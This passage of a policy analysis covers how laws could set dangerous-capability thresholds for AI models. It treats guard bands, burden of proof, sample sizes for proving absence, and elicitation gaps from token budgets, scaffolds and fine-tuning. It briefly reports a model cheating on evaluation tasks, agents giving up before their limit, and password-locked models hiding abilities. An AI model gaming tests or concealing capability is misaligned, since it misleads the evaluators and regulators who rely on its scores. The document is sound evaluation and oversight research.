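Simple acceptance compares the point estimate with the limit, so Opus 4.6 is over the 8-hour limit and under the 40-hour one. Its interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and includes both limits. An authority that has to prove excess needs the whole interval to lie above the limit, and a developer that has to prove compliance needs it to lie below, so neither can prove its case at either limit.

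| Decision rule | 8-hour limit | 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | over | under |
| Proof of excess | counts as under | counts as under |
| Proof of compliance | counts as over | counts as over |

Under either guarded rule, the outcome for this model is the same at any legal limit between 5.3 and 66 hours. A legislature could raise the limit from 8 hours to 40 without changing the outcome, but shifting the burden of proof would reverse it at any limit in that range.

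METR's interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so the guarded rules in the table require 97.5% certainty. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal distribution, with a different width on each side of the estimate to match the interval, the probability that Opus 4.6's horizon is above 8 hours is about 83%, and the probability that it is above 40 hours is about 8%. Requiring 95% certainty would therefore give the same verdicts as the table. At 90%, the developer could prove that the horizon is below 40 hours, and at 80% the authority could also prove that it is above 8.

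Simple acceptance doesn't require choosing a confidence level, but its result depends on how the analysis is done. When METR (2026) left out the public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would put it under the 8-hour limit. Capping all task lengths at 8 hours lowered recent models' horizons by only 10 to 15%, so Opus 4.6 would stay over the limit. A law that uses the point estimate therefore has to fix the analysis in advance, or different analysts may reach different verdicts.

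### A guard band of nine months

For time horizons, a guard band divides the limit by a factor. The upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate (66/12). If that factor applied generally, a developer who had to prove compliance with a 40-hour limit would need an estimate of at most about 7.3 hours, or about 87 minutes for an 8-hour limit.

The best models' time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so the factor also corresponds to a period of time:

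3.6 × log₂(66/12) = 3.6 × 2.46 ≈ 8.9 months.

The duties would therefore apply to the leading developers about nine months before their models reached the legal limit. If the authority instead had to prove that a model exceeded the limit, the relevant factor would be 12/5.3, or about 2.3, and the duties would apply about four months after the models reached it. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer would release three or four models during the nine months its models were in the guard band.

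Whether this is acceptable depends on the duty. Nine months' warning may be welcome for a duty to report, since a developer needs time to prepare its security. But a ban on release that applied nine months early would block products that the legislature meant to allow.

The length of the guard band in months also depends on the pace of progress. The same factor corresponds to 10.6 months at the 131-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated in January, and to more than 13 months at the 165-day doubling time estimated from the older tasks. The factor also varies between models. It was about 4.2 for Opus 4.5 and about 2, or one doubling, for earlier models.

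Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a single multiplier would also represent different amounts of ability at different levels. For example, a 5.5-fold increase requires much less improvement from 3 minutes than from 30.

Earlier results give some reason to doubt the 66-hour figure. If the estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 was right, the horizon would have had to double about every three weeks between the two releases to reach 66 hours. A regulator could justify a narrower guard band by using the trend in earlier results as a prior, but that prior would be least reliable when a model breaks the trend, which is when a threshold is most needed.

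### Refusing to count an imprecise test

A law could disregard test results that are too imprecise instead of widening the guard band. German courts already disregard blood results that scatter by more than 10%. A capability law might require, for example, that the upper end of the interval be no more than twice the estimate. This rule would exclude the result for Opus 4.6 but accept those for many earlier models.

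The law would still need a rule for cases where no test qualifies. If developers have no duties for a model without a valid result, the strongest models will be the first to become exempt, because tests run out of tasks that are difficult enough for them. If the duties apply until somebody produces a valid result, the uncertainty again counts against the developer. The EU's presumption based on training compute is an example of the second approach.

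Reducing the factor from 5.5 to 2 would take about six times as many tasks, assuming that the new ones are independent and that the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, so it would need about 95 more. If these averaged 40 hours and four people did each one at $50 an hour, the cost would be 95 × 4 × 40 × $50, or $760,000, which a leading developer could easily afford.

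Time is probably the bigger obstacle. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a suite that takes a year to build may be too easy by the time it is finished. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

### Pass rates and proof of absence

A threshold can also be a success rate, like the 50% in the invented law on computer break-ins. Heron scored 47% with a standard uncertainty of 3 points. At 95% certainty, an authority could prove that a model exceeds the threshold if it scored about 55% or more, and the developer could prove compliance if it scored 45% or less. Heron's score falls between the two, so neither side could prove its case, but a guard band of 5 points is manageable.

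Low thresholds are harder. Suppose a law applies unless a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at some dangerous step. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With 20 attempts and no success, the bound is 13.9%. With 100 it is 3%, and it takes 299 attempts to get below 1%. Getting below 0.1% takes about ten times as many. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have enough prompts for the 1% threshold, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for 0.1%. A model that gave harmful output at that rate would give none across all 2,100 prompts about 12% of the time.

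The three decision rules give the following results for the 1% threshold, using 95% certainty for the guarded ones.

| Successes in 299 attempts | Point estimate | Proof of excess | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under | under | under |
| 1–2 | under | under | over |
| 3–6 | over | under | over |
| 7 or more | over | over | over |

Developers of fairly safe models need many attempts to prove compliance this way. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of going 299 attempts without a success. To give it an 80% chance of passing, a tester would need to run about 2,000 attempts and allow a few successes.

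*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at ICML 2026) treats the problem as a one-sided statistical test. It also offers a sequential version, in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. When the capability is absent, this reduces the average number of attempts by up to 40%. The stopping rule must be set in the test plan, because a tester who stops whenever the results look good will certify too many models.

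Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several abilities at once. If a developer claims that ten abilities are all absent, and each claim has a 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by ten, so each ability needs 528 attempts without a success instead of 299. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several well-known negative findings rested on too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

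### Where independence fails

The 299 attempts must be independent, but in capability tests they often are not. Suppose a tester runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no success. If all 300 attempts are independent, the upper bound on the success rate is 1%. If the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, as GPT-5 mostly did in METR's tests near its time horizon, the repeats add no information and the bound rises to 9.5%.

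Similar prompts cause the same problem. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of attempts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 10 and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 attempts are worth about 157. With groups of 25 they are worth about 88. Kaur treats the correction as approximate when successes are rare.

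METR's method of randomly resampling whole task families accounts for this kind of dependence, but it cannot measure uncertainty when every attempt failed. Every resample will also contain only failures, so the calculated interval will run from zero to zero.

More repeats are still useful when the outcome varies from run to run. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports that, out of 20 tasks, the smallest AI agent model caused damage on 7 and the most capable on 1. On that one task, however, 84% of runs showed no damage, so a tester would need 18 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing any.

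Prompts are even more dependent when an expert adapts each one to the model's previous answers. Kaur counts a campaign of a hundred such prompts as one trial, since they all follow one line of attack. A single campaign can still be strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If fixed prompts triggered harm at a rate of 0.1% in a dangerous model and 0.05% in an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 prompts, none triggering harm, to provide the same evidence. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and a tester would have to establish them for the campaign used.

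Dependence between attempts also affects how likely repeated attempts are to produce a success after release. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts tend to fail for the same reason, that chance may stay near 1%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies certificates for an agent's chance of completing a task within a set number of attempts, warns that audits do not test the certificates' assumptions. Changing an assumption can substantially change the certified number of attempts.

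### Certification and a borrowed guard band

Levy and Perl (2026) propose a two-stage certification procedure in *Bounding the Black Box*. A public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, which is compared with the acceptable probability. This procedure requires proof of compliance and separates the political choice from the measurement, unlike the first conformity factor for car emissions.

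They take their standard from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours. A manufacturer would need about three billion hours without failure to show this by testing alone, according to the formula for zero successes. The proposed tool needs far fewer trials because it assumes that the system's confidence in its highest-rated wrong answer is normally distributed when the input varies slightly. It then calculates the small probability of failure from the tail of that distribution, much as PTB did for speed cameras.

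Levy and Perl acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold, for example when language models read text with random typing errors. The tool also leaves out deliberate attacks, and they demonstrate it on automatic braking. With dangerous capabilities, the worry is often that someone is trying to make the model succeed, so the division into two stages is more useful there than the tool itself.

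In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) borrow directly from OIML's 2012 guide. They trained models to locate a person in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic sensor. When they returned to one mine 34 months later, they could reach only 42 of the 95 combinations of place and walking direction that the models had learned. A model guessing at random would choose one of the other 53 in 55.8% of cases. Their rule requires that, in 95% of repeated trainings, the model choose one of those 53 in less than 27.9% of cases, half the random rate.

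They describe the gap between 55.8% and 27.9% as a guard band, but it only loosely resembles one. The gap is half the chance level regardless of how precise the measurement is, so it sets how much better than chance a model must be. They point out that their main criterion, on the precision of the location, has no guard band.

Judging a model by its weak runs instead of its average is more widely useful. One configuration easily passed a test based on the mean, although its 5% quantile (the level that only 5% of training runs fell below) was less than a tenth of what guessing would achieve. For a dangerous capability, the strongest runs matter instead. Without assuming a distribution, a 95% confidence bound on a 5% or 95% quantile requires at least 59 independent runs, by the same formula that gives 299 for a 1% rate.

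### Who should bear the doubt

The case for making developers bear the doubt starts from the fact that every decision rule, even simple acceptance, is a choice about who bears it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that any acceptance threshold under the AI Act, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems, reflects a judgement about which errors matter. They expect technical standards to leave most of these judgements to providers, subject to later review by the authorities.

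The next step is that the choice should depend on the costs of the two mistakes. Let P be the probability that a model is over the limit, and L the cost of missing a dangerous model divided by the cost of an unnecessary duty. Applying the duty has the lower expected cost if

P > 1 / (1 + L).

If a miss is as bad as a needless delay, the duty should apply when the probability that the model exceeds the threshold is above 50%, which amounts to simple acceptance. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the duty should apply above 5%, so the developer has to prove compliance with 95% certainty. Kaur uses the same comparison to set the size of a test. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and harm rates of 0.5% and 1% are equally likely beforehand, a tester needs 915 attempts without harm to decide that the rate is 0.5%. For rates a hundred times lower, the tester needs about 92,000.

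Speeding and alcohol laws give the person measured the benefit of the doubt because the consequence is punishment. Requiring 95% certainty before fining a driver implies that a wrongful fine is 19 times as bad as failing to fine a driver who was speeding. This is reasonable for punishment, and missing one driver who was 2 km/h over the limit usually does little harm.

A capability duty need not be a punishment. It may only require a developer to report a result, run more tests or protect the model's weights, none of which implies wrongdoing. Alaska's Supreme Court drew a similar distinction when it allowed legislators to disregard the margin of error for licence revocations. The harm from a missed danger may be very large and fall on people who had no say in the test. The developer is best placed to reduce the uncertainty because it has the model and can usually pay for better evidence.

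If all this is right, the developer should have to prove that its model is under the limit. The weakest premise is that the harm is large. Where a threshold concerns something minor, L may be close to 1 or below it, and the argument no longer favours requiring proof of compliance. The argument also doesn't show that every part of the law should err towards caution. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends building safety margins into the thresholds and erring on the side of safety when data are scarce. A legislature that does this and then also requires proof of compliance allows for the same uncertainty twice. If it lowers a 40-hour limit to 20 hours as a precaution and then applies the factor of 5.5, the duty starts at an estimate of 3.6 hours.

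The most obvious objection is that, at a factor of 5.5, models far below the limit would have the same duties as models above it, and a regulator with limited staff might spend most of its time on harmless ones. Legislators can reduce this problem by grading the consequences, since L differs from one measure to another. The table uses invented cost ratios and the probabilities calculated for Opus 4.6.

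| Consequence | L | Applies above | 40-hour limit (P = 8%) | 8-hour limit (P = 83%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the result | 99 | 1% | yes | yes |
| Run further tests | 19 | 5% | yes | yes |
| Strict security | 4 | 20% | no | yes |
| Delay release | 1 | 50% | no | yes |
| Fine for exceeding the limit | 1/19 | 95% | no | no |

This resembles the two-step nandrolone test on farm animals. Grading also makes the legal limit matter somewhat again, because the developer's duties for the model now differ between the two laws. But the intermediate stage could become permanent if tests never improve. Setting a deadline could help, with stricter duties applying afterward unless the developer has produced a more precise result. L should be high for publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall them.

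Critics could also object that developers need to know in advance what their duties will be. If the acceptance limit depends on the width of each tester's interval, two models with the same estimate may have different duties. As with the German limit for blood alcohol, a regulator could calculate the guard band once for a specified test and publish the acceptance limit as a single number, then revise it when the test changes. Developers would then be more certain of the rule, although a model close to the acceptance limit could still fall on either side by chance.

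Certainty matters even more if a developer can be fined for breaking a duty. The authority should therefore decide separately whether the duty applies and whether the developer broke it. Doubt about the model's ability can be enough to create the duty, but the authority must still prove that the developer failed to carry it out. It can easily prove that a developer obtained a result above the published acceptance limit and did not report it, even though it may be impossible to prove that the model's true time horizon is above 40 hours.

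The objection about cost is harder to answer. A few hundred automated attempts may be cheap, but long tasks with human timings are expensive, especially for small developers. Publicly funded test suites would spread the expense, but they would not compensate users when a useful model arrives months late. L should therefore include users' losses from the delay as well as the developer's costs. A legislature that ignores the losses from unnecessary duties will set those duties too broadly.

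### What developers gain from a precise test

The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. Suppose the threshold is again 1% and the developer chooses the number of attempts. One model is dangerous, with a true success rate of 3%, and another is comfortably safe, with a rate of 0.1%. The table shows the chance that the duty will apply to each model, with 95% certainty required in both cases.

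| Independent attempts | Dangerous model, authority must prove excess | Safe model, developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 100% |
| 299 | 79% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 0.4% |

If the authority must prove that a model exceeds the limit, the developer of a dangerous model gains from running 20 attempts instead of 299, because a small test is enough to leave the authority without proof, even if the developer hides nothing. If the developer must prove compliance instead, 20 attempts can never be enough for a 1% limit, even if the model fails every time. The developer of a safe model therefore has a good reason to pay for 1,000. This is perhaps the best practical argument for requiring proof of compliance, because it holds even if nobody can agree on L.

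The incentive can still fail if developers choose which results to submit. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-attempt test. If its developer runs the test ten times and submits only the best result, the chance rises to about 40%. Kaur recommends that developers register the sampling plan and decision criteria before testing, which would make selective reporting easier to detect. The plan should also specify how the results will be analyzed.

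Requiring proof of compliance rewards developers for reporting a narrow uncertainty interval, whether or not it contains the true value. A developer can get one by running thousands of attempts with poor tools and short time limits. If the model fails them all, the upper bound on its success rate will be very low, even though a better-equipped user might succeed quickly.

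## Elicitation and the missing reference: why a fixed margin does not bound what a model can do

A legislature could try to cover that difference with a fixed margin, similar to the German deduction of 3 km/h. If a developer's test gave Heron 47%, for example, the law might add 10 points and compare 57% with the threshold. But the German deduction works because of what the authorities know about a camera before they use it, and they know much less about an AI test.

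### What a fixed margin presupposes

Let A(e) be the success rate that a model reaches with elicitation method e, leaving random error aside. A law on misuse is about the methods that some group of people could use, such as criminals with a certain budget. The highest success rate within their reach is

A_max = max A(e), over all methods e available to them.

A test uses one method, e₀, and leaves an elicitation gap of A_max − A(e₀). A margin of m points is enough only if

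A_max − A(e₀) ≤ m.

Trying more methods can establish a lower bound on the gap, but not an upper bound. The later tests of Heron revealed a gap of at least 19 points, so a margin of 10 would have been too small. A fourth team might find an even larger gap.

A speed camera avoids this problem partly because a car has one speed as it passes, whereas a model's success rate varies with its budget. In a July review of possible metrics, METR (2026) lists several ways to turn these rates into one number. A tester can report the score at a fixed budget, the score at which a larger budget hardly helps, or the largest budget at which the model still matches a person who has the same budget. The second does not exist if the score never levels off, and the third has no finite value if the model beats people at every budget.

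Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose. In the measurement theory he draws on, a numerical scale must preserve a real ordering, such as "at least as capable as". If one model outperforms another on a small budget but does worse on a large one, no single number can rank them unless the budget is specified.

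PTB also has an independent reference, the sensors in the road. For AI, nobody has an instrument that measures a model's true ability. A more skilled team may get a higher score, but that score is still only a lower limit on what the model can do.

PTB knows a camera's largest error before it is first used. AI testers can measure elicitation gaps only on existing models, and the next model may respond differently to the same effort.

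Incomplete elicitation tends to make a score too low, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with more help. The size of this error is less clear. Other errors can push a score either way. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Counting attempts in which the model had cheated would have raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes, so the score would have been too high if METR had not noticed the cheating.

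Finally, the object has to stay the same after the test. Later events can't change how fast a car was going when its speed was measured. But when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. AISI concluded that capability can jump without a new model release. Even if a developer leaves the model unchanged, users may find better methods, and they may be able to afford more computation as prices fall.

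### Elicitation as a systematic error

Most benchmark reports treat a model's errors as random, so that averaging over many questions gives its true ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, consider this unrealistic for AI and propose, for question i,

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ.

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the underlying ability and ε is random error. The terms between θ and ε are the systematic effects of the question's wording x, of settings h such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, and of context c, such as the general instructions. Repeating a test with the same wording, settings and context averages out only ε.

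Jo and Wilson assume that the effects of wording average to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question, so a tester could vary the phrasing and take the mean. That mean suits a law about how a model usually performs, but a law about what somebody could achieve with the model depends on the best combination of wording, settings and context. Heron's three tests average 57%, but an attacker would choose the method that gave the best result, 66%.

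### How much more effort brings out

*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that Apollo Research described an "evals gap" in 2024, after models that had failed without tools often succeeded with better elicitation. The same year, METR found that on some tasks elicitation mattered much more than the model version. More recent experiments have measured this effect, mostly by varying the token budget.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the largest effect. AISI ran models on narrow hacking tasks and counted an attempt as a failure if it had not succeeded within a given number of tokens. The best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A budget 20 times as large made the horizon about 7 times as long, an average increase of 57% for each doubling of the budget.

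One reason is that long tasks need more tokens. Across AISI's hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens with which any model solved a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a person. A small token budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first. An extreme case is an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed with a limit of 10 million.

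AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on this network and a simulated industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

Larger budgets help less on other kinds of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with much larger budgets than usual. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in half of the attempts it was told after each answer whether that answer was correct. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget.

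| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

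The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 tasks. The size of the "elicitation gap" also depends on the token budget the first tester used. AISI's summary gives a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks because it compares 10 million tokens with 1 million, and most of that gain comes before the usual maximum budget.

The scoring was also generous, since a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt and succeed if any of them was correct. A user who receives 20 answers may not know which one to trust. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer is reasonable for computer break-ins, though, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

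Scaffolds can matter as much as budgets. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between the best and the worst scaffold, excluding runs interrupted by a software fault. The difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures, and part of it may be due to the baseline scaffold having different tools. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. Opus also gained more from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on the scaffold.

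He also cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation.

More elaborate tools do not always help. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with their developers' coding tools. Neither model did significantly better than with METR's general scaffolds, and Claude Code beat them in only 50.7% of the bootstrap samples. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its time horizon. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed a model's success rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40.

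These results are compatible with AISI's. Extra effort seems to help most when a model can check its own work and still has unsolved tasks within its reach, and METR's budgets were already large. But a tester with only a low-budget score can't tell whether more effort would raise it much. Even when the score stops rising as the budget grows, the model may be able to do more. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of long hacking tasks, agents often gave up or judged a task impossible before reaching their limit, while another way of managing the same model's work kept producing gains late in the run.

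Neither McFadyen and colleagues nor Starace fine-tuned any models. Someone who steals or downloads a model's weights could fine-tune the model and might bring out more capability, as fine-tuning did in *The Elicitation Game*. The measured gains are therefore lower limits too.

### Defining ability as the score under a fixed protocol

A legislature could make the gap legally irrelevant by regulating the score under a prescribed protocol, as many did when they defined drink-driving by breath alcohol. The protocol would fix the tasks, scaffold, tools, instructions, token budget and number of attempts. The measurand would be something like "the success rate with these tools and 2.5 million tokens per attempt". Two laboratories could compare their results, an ordinary guard band could deal with the random error, and developers would know in advance what counts.

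However, a model's score may not reflect how dangerous it is. Suppose the legal limit were an 80% time horizon of 8 hours on AISI's hacking tasks. The best models would be far below the limit with 2.5 million tokens per task and far above it with 50 million, and an attacker would not have to keep to the token budget in the test protocol.

The relationship between a protocol's score and the ability within an attacker's reach changes with each generation of models, whereas breath alcohol has a fairly stable relationship with impairment because human bodies hardly change from year to year. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the time horizon trend was about 60% steeper with the large budget than with the small one. If the doubling time were five months with the small budget, it would be about three with the large one, so a protocol tied to the small budget would fall further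 behind with every release.

A protocol could instead require testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving. AISI is working on such "minimum informative budgets". McFadyen and colleagues describe a curve as having little growth left if, at the largest budget tested, it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the last doubling could add at most about 0.3 points. In a test with 1,000 attempts, like Heron's, that is about three successful attempts. If the law used this criterion, one or two late successes could decide whether the test was valid.

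Finding the plateau can also take a lot of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and at this rate it would take about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

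AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so 1,000 of them would cost about $10,000. If the cost grows in proportion to the token limit, 1,000 runs at 650 million tokens would cost about $130,000. A leading developer could easily pay this, but may have more trouble finding the time. AISI notes that some evaluations already need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid releases leave less time to run them.

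If the score keeps rising as the test budget grows, the legislature has to decide whose misuse it wants to prevent. It could ask, for example, what a criminal group could do with $1,000 per target. This is a policy decision, like the choice of the legal limit itself. A budget in money instead of tokens has the advantage that the test automatically becomes more demanding as computation gets cheaper.

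A fixed protocol therefore works well for establishing who has a duty, provided that legislators don't treat a low score as proof of safety. It needs a review date, because the relationship between its scores and real misuse can change even when every laboratory applies it correctly.

### Correcting the score by a factor

Another approach is to estimate from experiments how much results improve with better elicitation, and multiply every score by that factor. Regulators did something similar when they multiplied emission limits by a conformity factor. On AISI's hacking tasks, the factor for going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would be 7, so a score of 2 hours would count as 14 hours.

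But the factor depends heavily on the model and the tasks. Quadrupling the budget hardly changed Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's software tasks. At AISI's average of 57% per doubling, the horizon would have become about 2.5 times as long. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that most models stopped improving after about 50 tool calls on one set of hacking tasks, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800. On defensive tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 earned most of its points for less than $0.80 per task, and more spending brought no meaningful improvement.

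Any factor would also go out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest budget a model can use effectively has grown over time. A factor based on last year's models would tend to be too small for this year's, at least on tasks where extra tokens help. The emission margin tended to become too large instead, because better instruments justified a smaller one.

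A developer could cite METR's experiment and ask for a factor close to 1, while a safety group could cite AISI's and ask for 7. Both would be using sound evidence. The Joint Research Centre settled part of the dispute over drift by measuring the drift, but the regulator could not do the same here without a reference that shows the true gap.

A uniform factor would also penalise careful testers. A factor of 1.4 would raise the first team's score for Heron from 47% to 66%, about what the third team measured, but it would also raise the third team's score to 92%. A developer could therefore get a lower corrected score by testing less thoroughly. To avoid this, the factor would have to shrink as the tester's effort grows, but effort in designing a scaffold or fine-tuning a model has no agreed unit.

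A narrower correction is more defensible. A tester could run a random sample of the tasks with a very large token budget and use the results to adjust the score for the rest. The correction would come from the model under test, as when a technician calibrates an individual instrument. AISI is developing methods to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which could further reduce the compute needed. The correction would account only for the token budget, so the corrected score would still be a lower limit on what the model might do with a better scaffold or fine-tuning.

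### Making developers justify their elicitation

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review these justifications. One such assumption is that the testers brought out the abilities that matter.

How far a developer can justify this depends on the threat. To test for misuse by the public, the developer can give its testers more access than any user will have, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. If the testers still fail, users with weaker methods will probably fail too, and the elicitation gap may even be negative. This reasoning fails once someone steals or publishes the weights, because attackers then have the same access as the testers and more time.

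A model that acts on its own is a harder case, because there is no human attacker whose resources the testers could match or exceed. The testers would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart consider it unclear how anyone could currently justify a claim to have done so.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included such declarations. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and assumed in its assessment that they were true, but did not verify them. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve the report.

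A duty to justify assumptions could easily become a formality. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Many companies used phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether they have kept a commitment. A developer could describe its elicitation just as vaguely.

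A regulator could ask developers precise questions about budgets, scaffolds, fine-tuning and known failures, using a form similar to Jo and Wilson's "Evaluation Card", on which testers document and defend their modelling choices. Investigators can find out from internal documents and staff whether a developer knew of a better elicitation method and left it out, although nobody can prove that no better method exists. The regulator could then penalise a false declaration even if experts still disagreed about the model's ability.

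Barnett and Thiergart would go further and let regulators stop development if a justification is inadequate. They also think nobody can yet justify a claim to have fully elicited a model's autonomous abilities, so a strict version of their rule could halt frontier development until methods improve. A legislature that did not want this could instead require stronger security or a second test when a justification is weak.

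Developers would also have to retest when their assumptions no longer hold. The law could require this after a change to the model, after a large fall in the price of computation, or when a new method clearly raises the scores of similar models. To limit disputes about what "clearly" means, an authority could try each new method on a small, secret set of tasks and order a full retest only if the score rises by an amount fixed beforehand. However, a retest comes too late to protect weights that the developer has already published.

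Of the three approaches, only this one deals with improvements nobody foresaw at the time of the test. It works best with a fixed protocol, which gives the reviewers a common starting point.

### What approval of a test method could mean

When PTB approves a speed camera, it vouches that the readings stay within a stated distance of the true speed. An authority that approved an AI test could not promise this, but it could confirm that the tasks work, that the scoring program marks answers correctly, and that another laboratory gets a similar score for the same model.

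The authority could also check whether the method finds abilities it already knows are there. *The Elicitation Game* used password-locked models, so the researchers knew what a good method should recover. The authority should reject a method that misses these abilities, but success shows only that the method works on abilities someone hid on purpose. Those may be easier or harder to recover than abilities nobody has thought to look for.

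National AI institutes have begun to study how much such methods vary. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by bodies from Singapore, Japan, the UK and several other countries. The cybersecurity part tested two models on two sets of hacking tasks under different settings. On one set, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered one model's average score by about 39%, and changing the prompt lowered its success rate from 67.5% to 62%. Extra tokens stopped improving results before 1 million, and ten attempts per task gave hardly more certainty than five. An approved protocol would have to specify temperature and prompts as carefully as a speed camera's manual specifies the angle to the road.

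The exercise also showed why outsiders need the raw results. An automated scan of transcripts (step-by-step records of what the models did) from the same set of tasks found that in about half of the runs the model tried to open a file that was missing, corrupted or in the wrong format. The scan also flagged internet access failures in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. Some of the models' apparent inability may therefore have come from faults in the test. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns more generally that a pass rate can hide software bugs and does not show how a model reached its result.

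A second body can use the fixed protocol and the raw results to repeat the test, check whether the score is right, and look for such faults. It should also be free to depart from the protocol, because only an attempt to get a higher score can reveal part of the elicitation gap.

The presumption that an approved method gives the right result does not carry over to AI capability tests. German courts accept a speed reading unless there are concrete signs of an error. If they treated a low AI score the same way, a developer's model would be presumed to be below the threshold until somebody demonstrated the ability that the test missed, which would take the elicitation effort that the test left out.

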